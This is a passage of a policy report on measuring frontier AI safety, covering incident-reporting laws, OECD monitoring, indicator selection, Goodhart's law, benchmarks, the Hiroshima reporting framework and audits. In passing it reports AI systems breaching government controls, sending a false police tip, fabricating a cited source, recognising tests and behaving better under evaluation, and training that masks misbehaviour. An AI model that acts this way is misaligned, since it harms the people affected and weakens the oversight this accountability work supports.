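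The AI Act sets no deadline in days for frontier models, but it requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). The deadlines in days come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can use to demonstrate that they comply. It allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A developer that has not signed the code has no numerical deadline, so a scorer can't tell whether its report was on time.

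The European Commission's *Article 73* sets out the Act's reporting deadlines for high-risk systems, but they have little practical effect yet. The article has applied since August 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, but a 2026 amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Commission is also behind on its guidance for companies, which the Act required by 2 August 2025. It published only a draft for consultation, on 26 September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

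The definitions differ even more than the deadlines. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers events that lead "directly or indirectly" to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses a much narrower term, "critical safety incident", which covers four things:

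- access to or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

New York State Senate's *S. 8828* copies this definition but gives companies three days to report instead of 15. It also sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for each later one.

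Neither of the two 2026 cases would meet the American definition. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the Australian agent got around Services Australia's controls, not OpenAI's. An equivalent breach in Europe might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's code, which would have given OpenAI five days to report it instead of the 30 it took. The two companies' on-time score under California law is 0 out of 0, which a tracker should show instead of 100%.

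Even when an incident meets every definition, the reporting deadlines can differ. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and seriously injures someone, and the immediate danger has passed. Staff have good reason to suspect the model on 5 March and confirm its role on 20 March. The report is due on 8 March in New York and on 20 March under the EU code. California's law does not define "discovering", so its deadline could be 20 March or 4 April. A report on 18 March would be late only in New York. A tracker should therefore calculate the share of reports filed on time separately for each law and use the median delay in days to compare companies.

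That median will be harder to calculate than it should be. California, New York and the EU code all require reports to include the date of the incident, but not the date on which the company found out about it. Every deadline depends on that second date, and adding it to the reporting forms would take almost no work.

Outsiders won't see the forms in any case, because California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency services office must produce a yearly report of anonymised and aggregated information, according to the section of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. New York's reports start a year later. If those reports gave the number of incidents, the median delay and the share reported on time, they would supply two of the three indicators without naming any company.

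Official counts will also miss incidents that go to other regulators. Under the EU's draft guidance, companies in sectors with equivalent reporting rules would use the AI Act's channel only for violations of fundamental rights, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. An AI failure at a power company would then appear in the cybersecurity statistics, and the AI total would be too low.

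### The OECD's monitor and counts from the news

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts incidents without waiting for companies to report them. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to scan a large daily feed of news articles, pick out those about harm from AI, and group articles on the same event. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system led to harm, and a hazard as one in which it could plausibly have done so. The definition covers harms similar to those in the AI Act. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) compares the two definitions and describes how hard it is to judge consistently when an incident is serious enough to report.

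In 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework, a list of 29 items for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory. Governments can use it to keep records that are comparable across countries. It does not require anyone to report incidents and sets no deadline.

The monitor is public and covers many countries, but a count drawn from the news measures what journalists write about. They are likely to report a false tip to a murder investigation, but may never report a faulty system that wrongly refuses a few hundred people a benefit. Countries with few English-language newspapers will probably seem to have fewer incidents than they do. A quarterly count based on publication dates can also put incidents in the wrong quarter. Claude sent its false tip in July, but the story appeared in October, after Anthropic had disclosed it.

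Counting news reports also makes companies that disclose incidents look worse than those that don't. Reporters learned of the Philadelphia tip because Anthropic told the police and published a report. Otherwise, the tip would still be in a spam folder. News reports are therefore more useful for finding incidents that companies failed to report than for measuring trends. Similarly, the EU's code calls for developers to check media reports, social media and incident databases for incidents involving their own models.

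### How much a small number can show

A 50% rise in a country's serious incidents, from 10 one year to 15 the next, is well within chance variation. If the risk had not changed, each of the 25 incidents would have been equally likely to fall in either year, like 25 tosses of a coin. The chance that 15 or more would fall in the second year is 21%, and the chance of a split at least that uneven in either direction is 42%.

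For a quick check, divide the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

(15 − 10) / √(15 + 10) = 5 / 5 = 1

A result below about 2 could easily be due to chance. A count of 10 would have to rise to 22 to pass that threshold, since 12 / √32 ≈ 2.1.

This test assumes that incidents happen independently, and AI incidents often don't. All four cases The Next Web describes occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. Such clusters make yearly counts vary more than they would if incidents were independent, so even a rise from 10 to 22 could come from one faulty set-up. Reviewers should look for shared causes before looking at the total.

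Medians and percentages can both mislead when there are few incidents. The median reporting delay for the Philadelphia and Australian cases is 19.5 days, which describes neither. If a company has three incidents in a year, one late report lowers its on-time share from 100% to 67%. A tracker with fewer than about ten incidents should list each one with its dates.

Zero is the easiest result to misread. If each use of a model has a probability p of causing an incident, the chance of seeing none in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which that chance is 5%:

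(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A developer that runs 1,000 tests without an incident can rule out an incident rate above about 0.3%, but not a lower one. If people then use the model a million times a day, there could still be 3,000 incidents a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without an incident. Running the same ten tasks 100 times each gives far less evidence than running 1,000 different tasks. The tests must also resemble real use.

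An official count of zero supports even weaker conclusions. California's first yearly report may well contain no incidents, because the legal definition of an incident is so narrow. Nobody publishes how many times people used the models that year, so no upper limit on the incident rate could be calculated. The tracker should record such a result as "none reported".

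## Choosing a small set of indicators

The five indicators for companies, four for governments and three for incidents give a tracker twelve candidates. Few ministers or board members will follow twelve figures from year to year, so the tracker has to choose a smaller set of KPIs, and about eight is realistic. Whoever comes out worst will dispute the choice, so the tracker should publish its criteria before it picks any indicators.

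### Six criteria

The six criteria below combine two overlapping sets of criteria for choosing indicators. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) lists relevance, analytical soundness, timeliness and accessibility. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) uses the acronym RACER: relevant, accepted by staff and stakeholders, credible to non-experts, easy to monitor, and robust against manipulation. A candidate indicator that falls between the two descriptions for a criterion gets 1 point.

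| Criterion | 2 points | 0 points |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Bears directly on preventing or limiting serious harm | Mostly concerns something else |
| Definition | Two scorers would nearly always agree | Scorers would have to guess what it means |
| Data | Scorers can find the answer for most companies or countries | Almost nobody publishes the answer |
| Change | Can move within a year, the length of one review cycle | Takes several years to move |
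| Cost | Days of work a year | Months of work a year |
| Gaming | Hard to improve without improving safety | Easy to improve without improving safety |

The Commission also wants indicators whose changes can be attributed to the policy behind them. That test suits an evaluation better than it suits a KPI, which only has to show whether a company or government has kept its commitment.

The data criterion causes the most trouble. The United Nations sorts the indicators for its Sustainable Development Goals, which are targets for 2030, into tiers. A Tier I indicator has an agreed method, and at least half the countries in every relevant region, with at least half the region's population, regularly produce the data. A Tier II indicator has an agreed method but lacks regular data. IAEG-SDGs' *Tier Classification for Global SDG Indicators* (2026) lists 165 indicators in Tier I, 61 in Tier II and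 eight whose parts fall into different tiers. A third tier, for indicators without an agreed method, is now empty.

None of the twelve AI candidates would reach Tier I, since they have no internationally agreed method. But the UN keeps indicators that lack data and uses their tiers to plan data collection. The OECD handbook similarly advises starting from what is desirable to measure, not from what is available. A tracker can follow both by putting relevant candidates without data on a waiting list and recording the event that would take each one off.

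### Leading and lagging indicators

A set also needs different types of indicator. Four of the twelve candidates are structure indicators, which concern rules or bodies: measurable framework, weakened commitments, testing body and the government's own AI. The other eight are process indicators, which show whether someone uses the rule or acts when something goes wrong. None is an outcome indicator, which would show whether harm has fallen.

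That is a real gap, but the raw incident count is too misleading to fill it. The Commission's toolbox explains that officials usually monitor a policy's immediate outputs instead of its effects on society because the outputs appear quickly and depend mostly on the people responsible, while the effects come late and have many other causes.

The chemical industry divides indicators in a more practical way. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), found that too many companies relied on failure data and so learned of a weak safeguard only after an accident. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) recommends two kinds of indicator for each important safeguard. Leading indicators come from routine checks that people are doing what the safeguard requires. Lagging indicators count the times the safeguard failed.

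For equipment that wears out, such as a pump that moves a toxic liquid, the safeguard is regular inspection. The leading indicator is the percentage of safety-critical equipment that staff inspected on schedule. The lagging indicator is the number of times that equipment broke down from wear, whether or not anyone was hurt.

Tracking both inspections and pump failures is most useful when the two indicators give different results. If inspections are behind schedule but nothing breaks, the company is probably measuring something too loosely related to the safeguard that matters. If pumps keep breaking even though inspections are on schedule, the inspections don't work.

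If outsiders test every major AI model before release by 2028 and models still break into government websites, then by HSE's reasoning the testers are checking for the wrong things. The opposite case is harder to interpret. If outsiders test few models and no incidents are known, the testing may be unimportant, but it is at least as likely that nobody has found the incidents. Operators usually notice a burst pump, but Anthropic took 72 days to notice that Claude had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

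### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern.

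There are at least four ways for this to happen, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), which takes them from work by Manheim and Garrabrant. A hospital that sets a target for waiting times could meet all of them:

- Regressional: the hospital with the shortest waits owes part of its lead to a quiet year, so a prize for it partly rewards luck.
- Extremal: cutting waits from three hours to one improves care, but cutting them to five minutes leaves doctors no time to read a patient's notes.
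- Causal: rich hospitals have both short waits and good care, and a poor one that shortens its waits doesn't become rich.
- Adversarial: staff write down a later arrival time.

The Commission gives waiting times as an example of an indicator that can do harm, because pressure to shorten them may lower the quality of treatment.

Among the candidate AI indicators, median reporting delay is the most vulnerable to deliberate gaming, because the company's own staff record the date of discovery. A company can also lower its median by quickly reporting trivial incidents. For example, one report after 30 days and four trivial ones after a day each give a median of one day, so the tracker has to count only serious incidents.

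Independent testing has a different weakness as an indicator, because a company gets as much credit for two days of testing as for two months. A tracker can reduce this problem by publishing how long each test lasted, but it can do much less about Goodhart's law within the tests, where companies may optimize for the results instead of for safety.

### Safety benchmarks

A tracker could add a thirteenth candidate, the average score of a company's models on public safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or scenarios. These scores are precise, inexpensive to collect and available often, but they would also be among the easiest figures to game.

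Training a model on scenarios that resemble a test can improve its score without reducing misbehaviour elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published by Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios resembling a test that tempts a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to about 3%, and to about 1% with more training data, but misbehaviour did not fall on separate audits that the training did not resemble. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

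In the same experiments, Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model to give users thoughtful advice about the users' own ethical dilemmas. This produced the same improvement on the test with a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, and the model also did better on the broader audits. An outsider who sees only a low test score therefore can't tell whether it reflects a real improvement or a narrow one.

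Models can also recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include two researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, asked 12 models to sort records of AI conversations and coding sessions into tests and real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model scored highest within each of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families. These scores measure how well models spot tests when asked to, and a model that can spot a test may still behave the same way in it as in real use.

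The evidence on behaviour is more mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) reports that 35 open models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests on average. When the prompt added that a grader would assess the answer, compliance fell to 13.2%, which fits the theory that models behave better under test. But when the prompt said that the situation was real, compliance fell further, to 12.2%. The safest conclusion is that a sentence of framing can change a safety score by about a third, which is a problem for a KPI.

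*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a third party that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model's output so often stated that it was in a test. The independent testing indicator would have counted that release as a yes. A tracker should record such a case as "tested, no verdict".

Even an honestly reported benchmark score measures little of a model's safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for predefined, known risks and 79% measure safety mainly by pass/fail rates. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with models' general ability, so a company's score can rise simply because its models have become more capable.

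### From twelve to eight

The scores below are the author's illustration, and another team could reasonably change many of them by a point. Whatever its total, a candidate that scores zero for data goes on the waiting list, and one that scores zero for gaming drops out. A zero for cost has neither effect, because a tracker can raise more money but can't buy data that nobody has published.

| Candidate | Relevance | Definition | Data | Change | Cost | Gaming | Total | Decision and main reason |
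|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable framework | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 | In: the texts are public, though a badly chosen threshold can pass |
| Independent testing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 | In: few releases to check, but a short test counts fully |
| External audit | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 | In: a company has published a summary or it hasn't |
| Evaluation before internal use | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | Waiting list: only one company in nine disclosed comparable dates |
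| Weakened commitments | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 | Out: a company that promises nothing gets a perfect score |
| Commitments in use | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | In: laborious, but the only one to cover all of a government's promises |
| Testing body | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | In: helps to explain changes in developers examined |
| Developers examined | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 | In: a short list of companies and a dated record for each |
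| Government's own AI | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Waiting list: few countries require disclosure |
| Median reporting delay | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 | In: needs days to discovery beside it |
| Reported on time | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | Waiting list: the reports are confidential |
| Published remedy | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 | In: shows whether the company changed anything |

Five candidates have 7 points, but only two of them are included, because the total does not decide the selection. If it did, a low cost could make up for missing data. The average benchmark score, for example, would get 2 points each for definition, data, change and cost, and 1 for relevance. Its total of 9 would equal that of independent testing, despite a zero for gaming.

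The testing body indicator is the weakest of the eight, and a tracker limited to seven could drop it. HSE's reason for pairing indicators is also a reason to keep this one. If the number of developers examined falls, the testing body's powers, staff and budget may explain why.

External audit scores only 1 for gaming because an auditor could write a summary from public documents alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a proper audit as one that draws on deep, secure access to non-public information. Adding this condition to a tracker's definition of external audit makes the indicator harder to game.

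The decision on the "weakened commitments" indicator was the closest. Its figure is a share of earlier commitments, so a team could give it 1 point for gaming and would then end up with nine KPIs.

Each indicator on the waiting list needs a trigger for adding it to the set. For "reported on time", the trigger could be a yearly report from California or New York that gives the share of incident reports filed on time. Adding this indicator would also bring the number on incidents from two to three. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* gives three per topic as the acceptable minimum.

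### Independent testing, written out

The Commission's toolbox has a template for describing an indicator. The version below adds an owner and a known weakness.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Major releases that outsiders with no financial tie to the company finished testing before release, divided by all major releases in the year |
| Terms | A release is major if the model becomes the company's most capable one on general sale. A tie means a fee, a shareholding or other significant business, but not free use of the model for testing |
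| Companies | The nine developers in the AI Safety Index |
| Unit | Percentage of releases, always with both counts |
| Source | System cards and the testers' own reports. Silence counts as "no, none disclosed" |
| Frequency | Scored at each release, published every January |
| Owner | A named member of the tracker's staff, with a second scorer |
| Baseline | To be measured for 2026 |
| Target | 56% of releases in 2028 |
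| Known weakness | Says nothing about the quality of a test, or about whether the model recognised it |

The closest figure to a baseline is from spring 2026, when two of nine flagship models (22%) passed. But that count included only one model from each company, while the indicator covers every major release in a year. Filling in the tracker's baseline field requires checking all the major 2026 releases.

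The target is the tracker's own, and no company has agreed to it. Five of the nine developers signed the White House accord, which promises an independent outside auditor or evaluator. If those five had every major release tested, and all nine released equally often, the result would be 56%. The target is somewhat stricter than what the five companies promised, because the accord doesn't forbid paying the evaluator.

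HSE also recommends a tolerance for each leading indicator, the point at which a deviation is reported to senior managers. It says managers should set this level, not the person responsible for the activity. With so few releases, a percentage would be slow to show a problem, so a better trigger is a single release without independent outside testing by a company that used to have its models tested that way.

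### Is eight enough?

The main argument for a small set of indicators is that people will use it. HSE warns that busy management teams lose interest in a long list and tells companies to avoid "KPI overload". It adds that a problem in one safeguard should prompt a wider review, so the few indicators don't have to detect every problem.

The scoring workload also matters. For nine developers and twenty countries, the eight KPIs need 105 scores a year (five for each developer and three for each country), or 210 if two people score everything. All twelve candidates would need 152 with one scorer. Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments needed 480 scores, and applying Stelling and colleagues' 65 criteria to twelve frameworks takes 780. That is feasible for a one-off study, but a tracker has to repeat the scoring every year.

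The argument against a small set is that whatever it leaves out tends to be neglected. Two of the three government KPIs reward dealing with frontier developers, and the third covers only what a government has signed. None rewards a ministry for telling welfare claimants that software helped to cut their benefits. An official who has limited time and is judged on these KPIs will probably attend to the developers first. The UN accepted a much longer list of 234 indicators for its goals and describes them all as equally important. The drawback is that 61 of them still lack regular data.

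The small set is better for a yearly headline, as long as readers can see what it leaves out. The tracker can publish its findings on the waiting-list indicators in an annex. It could also score one additional indicator each year without announcing in advance which one, so that companies and governments can't safely ignore the rest. It shouldn't change the eight indicators often, because each change breaks the comparison with earlier years. HSE suggests reviewing the whole set every few years.

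### Who should take part

HSE recommends involving senior managers, because they will act on the figures, and employees, who know how safeguards decay in practice. At AI companies, that means safety staff as well as the policy department. The OECD handbook recommends involving experts and stakeholders when choosing the concept and the data.

The companies and governments that the tracker will score should comment on the definitions, since they know which records exist. They shouldn't vote on the final set, because each would have a reason to favour the indicators on which it already does well, and together they could keep out the demanding ones. The group that chooses the set also needs people affected by AI decisions and regulators from countries without a frontier developer. Otherwise, none of its members will have a strong reason to defend an indicator on, for example, the government's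 own AI.

The United Nations expert group behind the development-goal indicators rotates its members and selects new ones through regional nominations. An AI tracker could choose its members the same way and exclude anyone who has recently worked for a company it tracks. It should also publish a record of each decision, including the candidate indicators it rejected and who objected.

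## Collecting and checking the evidence

Most of the evidence for a tracker's yearly scores will come from the companies and governments it scores, so its staff need to know how reliable each kind of evidence is.

### Six kinds of evidence

Suppose a company claims that, before releasing its latest model, it tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that it followed its own safety framework throughout. The table ranks the evidence a reviewer might have for these claims from weakest to strongest.

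| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own statement, such as a blog post | What the company claims, and since when | Whether the claim is true, or what the company left out |
| Public documents, such as the framework and the system card | The exact wording, which outsiders can compare with later versions and events | What staff did inside the company |
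| Answers to a fixed questionnaire | How the answers compare with other companies', and which questions the company skipped | Whether the answers are true |
| Outside testing | How the model behaved in the outsiders' tests | Whether the company followed its framework |
| Audit | Whether the company did what its framework requires | Whether the framework is good enough |
| Inspection by a body with legal powers | Records that the company would not have handed over | Anything the inspectors lack the skill or time to understand |

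The ranking can change with the question. If a reviewer only wants to know whether a company has published a framework, the published document is enough. Outside testing would rank above an audit for judging how dangerous a model is. Audits rank higher here because most commitments concern what a company does.

A company's own statement can be good evidence when it is unflattering. The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (2026) describes a model that put a document on the internet during development and then cited it as a source. Outsiders would probably never have found this out, and OpenAI had little reason to invent it. But OpenAI chose which six cases to publish, and it left out the Australian breach, which it already knew about.

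Public documents are more useful because their wording is fixed unless someone edits the page, so a scorer should save a dated copy of every page on the day of scoring.

Questionnaire answers are no more truthful than press releases, but everyone faces the same questions, so a missing answer stands out. American insurance regulators have drafted a guide for examining insurers' use of AI that pairs questions with requests for documents, so that examiners can corroborate what managers tell them, according to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026). For example, when an insurer says that a person reviews the AI's decisions, examiners consider whether reviewers ever overrule the AI and whether the insurer documents this.

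Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which has legal powers, supervises many large technology companies for the EU. It examined about 180 AI products between 2021 and 2025, usually before launch. According to A&O Shearman's *Irish Supervisory Authority DPC Publishes AI Insights Report* (2026), the regulator often expects access to documents, technology and commercially sensitive information, and may ask a company to pause a launch if it receives only general assurances. Companies generally take part voluntarily, and the recommendations are not binding. However, according to William Fry's *DPC AI Report Part 1* (2026), the regulator can fall back on its formal powers, as it did in 2024 when it obtained an injunction over X's use of personal data to train its Grok model. Companies probably answer more fully because of those powers.

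The Irish regulator doesn't certify that any product complies with the law, and its remit is personal data, not weapons or loss of control. The British and American testing institutes have the relevant expertise but, unlike the Irish regulator, no legal powers over developers.

A tracker should print the kind of evidence next to each score, so that readers can tell a company's own claim from an audited result. Some scores need two grades of evidence. Australian officials can confirm when OpenAI's email about the breach arrived, but only OpenAI knows when it discovered the breach, so the start date used to calculate the reporting delay still depends on the company's word.

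### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The main international questionnaire for AI companies is the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, which the OECD runs for the G7. It is meant to show how organisations apply the G7's October 2023 code of conduct. According to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, G7 ministers asked for monitoring tools in March 2024. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations that summer and launched it on 7 February 2025.

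Version 1 had 39 open questions in seven sections:

1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and securing information
3. reporting publicly on AI systems
4. governance and incidents
5. labelling AI-made content
6. safety research
7. benefits to people and the world

Organisations could write as much or as little as they liked, and the OECD published the answers in full.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington, is the most thorough study of the results. It reviewed the 24 reports that had arrived by late November 2025. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen of the reporting organisations had at least 250 employees and three had fewer than ten. They included a South Korean preparatory school and a small German consultancy, which described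 how it advises its clients.

The reports total 500 pages, with a median length of 17.5 pages. The shortest has 9 pages and the longest, Microsoft's, has 60, while Anthropic's has 10. Thirteen describe practices across the whole company, ten mix company policy with details of specific models, and one is mainly about models. A reader comparing how two companies tested similar models may therefore find a general policy in one report and test procedures in the other.

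Bogen and colleagues concluded that most answers were high-level and difficult to verify. Most organisations didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were piloting. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave figures such as error rates. This was partly because many questions took the form "Does your organisation do X?", which encouraged organisations to answer yes without giving details.

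The large model developers had the most staff to write answers but were not the most forthcoming. Some gave short, uniform answers that linked to their own publications. Links make change harder to track, because the company can edit the linked page after filing the report. A third of all the reports used links extensively.

Bogen and colleagues also surveyed people in the AI field and received 110 responses. About half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so this figure describes only the people they reached. They also interviewed civil society groups, companies and people who had helped design the framework. They found that the exercise helped company staff clarify responsibilities and spot gaps. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, are donors to Brookings, and one of the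 ten authors has since joined Amazon's cloud business. The study discloses both facts, and its criticism of large developers suggests that neither softened it much.

The OECD's own analysis of the first 20 reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, was more generous. The OECD (2025) announced it by saying that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. Nobody had checked the reports, so the evidence shows only that these organisations say they are taking such steps.

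### Why participants objected to rankings

For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), the Japanese academics Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi interviewed staff who had written the reports at 11 of the first 19 organisations, asking for their views on the reports. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes. Seven of the 11 organisations were Japanese and four were American, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other eight, including Anthropic, did not take part.

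Some interviewees had written for governments, others for business customers, the general public or their own colleagues. Several had not known whether to describe a model or the whole company, or how much detail to give.

In June 2025 the researchers presented a set of criteria and a sample ranking of the reports at a meeting in Tokyo, and some participants objected strongly. Ema and colleagues agreed with them, arguing that crude scores would discourage organisations from reporting and, as Goodhart's law predicts, lead companies to write reports to score well. They wanted readers to give organisations credit for openness when they publish a report, and suggested auditing under a separate scheme. In its slides for the OECD, the team made a narrower objection, that the framework is not meant for ranking "without considering the difference among participating company's business models" (Ema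 Lab, University of Tokyo (2025)).

The objection has some force because reporting is voluntary. A company that comes last in a ranking can stop filing, while a company that never filed has nothing to lose. But Bogen and colleagues point out that if readers can't tell strong practices from weak ones, a careful company gains little reputation by reporting. They also suspect that some companies dislike comparisons because these would expose gaps.

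A tracker can avoid most of this conflict by scoring practices rather than the reports about them. It can treat each answer as a dated claim and look for better evidence of it. For example, if a company says that outsiders test its models, the scorer can ask which outsiders and award points only once better evidence confirms the testing.

### Version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It aims to attract smaller firms. Respondents now state whether they develop models, build applications or use AI systems, so they can focus on the relevant questions. For tracking, the biggest change is that several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers.

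OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* includes a checkbox for "independent third-party red teaming" and a follow-up question on whether a national AI safety institute took part. The checkbox is close to the independent testing KPI but isn't enough to score it, because a company could tick it after paying a firm to test one minor model a month after release. Another question covers who has the authority to approve a release and what evidence the decision requires.

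The tick-boxes do make counting possible. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that 26 of 31 organisations build or use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight describe risk assessments that also cover the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. The lower figure is probably more informative, since writing a description takes more effort than ticking a box.

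By the time of the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, and the OECD (2026) encouraged them to do so by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis. It hasn't published the number of reports it had received by that date. It received 31 between June and September, according to its *Inside AI risk management*, and published them all on 2 October. It lists 16 under the second quarter and 15 under the third, so probably between 16 and 31 had arrived by 1 September.

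Four more organisations had reported by the end of November, bringing the total to 35. Only about 20 of the organisations that had pledged to report had done so, a little over a third. Amazon and Mistral AI had pledged but not reported, while Anthropic had reported but was not on the list of pledges. The pledge had no firm deadline, so a tracker should record organisations that pledged but have not reported as "not yet".

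The OECD has not yet published its next full analysis, which will now include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027. Until then, there are only two short articles by its staff. The new analysis will be hard to compare with the first because the questions have changed.

Repeat reporting is a better test of commitment than a pledge. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not filed again by the end of November 2026, more than a year after their first report. The OECD may remove organisations from its list of participants for this lapse, under the rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

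The OECD may remove an organisation whose report is inaccurate or whose conduct doesn't match the report. But its staff check only that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They don't assess the substance of the answers, so an outsider would have to discover a false one. The rules let the OECD request supporting information that is not public. If its staff did this for even a few reports a year, as the insurance examiners plan to do with their questionnaire, companies would have a reason to be careful about their answers.

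Coverage is a bigger obstacle for a tracker of frontier developers. Only three of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) have filed a report. Meta helped develop the questionnaire but has never answered it. At the time of the Brookings study, organisations from 13 countries that support the Hiroshima process were not eligible to file, including those from the United Arab Emirates, where G42 is based. The Center for AI and Digital Policy has urged the G7 to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law, which is probably the only way to get answers from unwilling companies.

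EU law already partly achieves that. A French safety organisation, CeSIA, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and code of practice and found that 80% of the questions touch on EU requirements. According to OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, 58% of those, or about 46% of all the questions, align strongly or partly. A company can therefore reuse much of its EU paperwork. The European Commission could also check a company's public answers against the evidence that the company must give it under the Act.

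### What an auditor needs

An auditor needs access, a standard to audit against, and independence from the client.

Auditors need access to a company's records and staff as well as its models. For example, if a company has promised to finish its tests for dangerous capabilities before its staff begin using a model widely, an auditor needs the log of when staff accounts first reached the model, the dated test records, and a conversation with the people who ran the tests. With only the system card, the auditor could check no more than the public can. The auditor must also choose which models and records to examine, because the company could otherwise select its best work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audits also cover information security and how the company makes its safety decisions.

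The same paper defines four assurance levels, from audits of limited duration at Level 1 to continuous checks at Level 4 designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. It recommends Level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI. But Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes Level 1 as some outside testing with limited access, similar to what the laboratories already arrange. By that description, a company could reach the baseline without changing much, so a tracker should record each audit's level as well as whether it took place.

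The standard is the text the auditor compares the company with. The simplest choice is the company's own framework, but a vague one is too easy to pass. An outside standard, such as the EU's code of practice, also makes results comparable. If the text uses words like "adequate", the auditor should publish a test for them before starting work. Under the White House accord, companies must name auditors by 31 December, but these auditors have no common standard, so their conclusions may be impossible to compare.

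The auditor independence rules mentioned earlier, in the Illinois law and the researchers' open letter, cover payment, shareholdings and other business. A company can still influence an auditor on a fixed fee if it can dismiss the auditor after a bad report or delay publication. One remedy is a multi-year contract that the company can end only with its board's approval and a published reason.

Readers usually can't judge how independent evaluators are because they aren't given the relevant information. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most reports on AI evaluations omit the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and type of access. The paper proposes a standard card for this information. Filling it in would take an auditor perhaps an hour.

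Few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer, and many of them have worked for one or hope to. A strict independence rule that excluded all of them would leave auditors who don't understand the systems. It is probably better to allow former employees on the team after a waiting period, disclose their history, and give the final decision to someone who has never worked for an AI company.

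### Evidence that has to stay secret

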